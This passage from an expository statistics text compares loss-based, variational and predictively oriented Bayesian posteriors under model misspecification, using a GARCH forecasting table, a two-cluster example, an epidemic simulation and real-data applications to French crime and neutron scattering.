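They prove that, under regularity conditions, the one-step forecasts from this posterior and from its variational approximation merge, meaning that the total variation distance between them converges to zero in probability. Both approach the forecast given by the single parameter value with the best long-run average score. The theorem therefore covers two forecasters who share a loss when one uses the posterior and the other uses its variational approximation. Forecasters with different losses may converge to different parameter values and never agree.

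They show both effects with a GARCH model of returns. When the true process was also GARCH, all the posteriors forecast about equally well. The table shows the results when the returns came instead from a stochastic volatility model in which variance tends to rise when prices fall. Entries are averages over 5,000 forecasts, with exact computation listed first and the variational approximation second.

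| Posterior built on | Log score | Score for lowest tenth | Score for 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | −0.564 / −0.563 | −0.375 / −0.375 | −2.347 / −2.347 |
| Score for lowest tenth | −1.019 / −1.016 | −0.334 / −0.334 | −3.447 / −3.421 |
| Score for 95% intervals | −0.655 / −0.655 | −0.399 / −0.399 | −2.203 / −2.203 |

Each posterior does best on the score it was built for, and on that score the exact and variational versions agree to within 0.0003. On other scores the differences can be larger, reaching almost 0.04 for a posterior built on the highest tenth of returns. Building a posterior this way puts little weight on fitting the rest of the distribution, so small differences in computation can affect it more there.

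### Posteriors that need not settle on one value

Loss-based posteriors still search for a single best parameter value. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, look for the best average of forecasts instead. Their starting point is that the ordinary posterior is the distribution Q over θ that minimises

−(1/n) Σ ∫ log p_θ(xᵢ) dQ(θ) + KL(Q, prior)/n.

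The first term scores the forecast of each θ separately and then averages the scores. The predictively oriented posterior averages the forecasts before scoring them, so it minimises

−(1/n) Σ log ∫ p_θ(xᵢ) dQ(θ) + KL(Q, prior)/n.

Other proper scoring rules can replace the logarithm. As n grows, the penalty for departing from the prior vanishes for both posteriors. The ordinary posterior then favours the single value θ*, while the predictively oriented posterior favours the average of forecasts closest to the truth.

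In the example with two clusters, a centre of 0 has an average log score of −27.9. A centre of 1.5 fits half the data well but the other half so badly that its average is −56.1. The ordinary Bayesian posterior therefore concentrates at 0. An equal mixture of centres at −1.5 and 1.5 reproduces the true distribution and scores −0.50, so the predictively oriented posterior concentrates around those two values. Roughly, each value's weight is the share of the data that it explains best. The predictively oriented forecast approaches the true distribution and ends up almost as far as possible from the ordinary Bayesian forecast, even if both forecasters have the same prior, model and data.

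If the model is correct, both posteriors concentrate on the true value and their forecasts agree, but the forecasts can also agree when the model is wrong. Suppose the measurements have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, while the model still assumes a standard deviation of 0.2. Averaging over several centres would only widen a forecast that is already too wide, so the best choice is a single centre at 0. Both forecasts then remain about 0.32 from the truth. McLatchie and colleagues write in their introduction that the posterior collapses to a point only if the model is correct. This is too strong, and in their abstract they limit the claim to "non-trivial" misspecification.

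The new posterior cannot be updated simply from its current form and the next observation alone, and its density has no explicit formula. McLatchie and colleagues (2026) approximate it using equally weighted averages of m parameter values, which standard sampling methods can handle. With a suitable weight on the data, they bound the forecast's expected divergence from the truth by three terms, up to constant factors: the divergence of the best possible average, an error that shrinks as data accumulate, and 1/m. The bound assumes that the best average has a finite divergence from the prior. This excludes the example with two clusters, because a prior with a density gives the two exact centres probability zero.

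They applied the method to simulated epidemics, using a standard model with constant infection and recovery rates. When the model was correct, the ordinary, loss-based and predictively oriented forecasts all approached the truth. When the infection rate fell from 0.25 to 0.20 partway through, the ordinary and loss-based forecasts settled on a single compromise and were overconfident, while the predictively oriented forecast was more uncertain. This is an improvement, but it is not ideal for forecasting the rest of the epidemic, because the method keeps weight on the old rate, which explains much of the record but no longer applies.

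Real data also favour the new method when the model is wrong. McLatchie and colleagues modelled crime in 85 regions of France in the 1830s, forecasting each region from the others. With m = 16, the predictively oriented forecasts had significantly better log scores than ordinary Bayes. In an experiment on neutrons scattering from calcium nuclei, the ordinary Bayesian 68% intervals contained only half the measurements. Physicists know that the model is a simplification, but the ordinary posterior narrows around the model's best-fitting value with every measurement.
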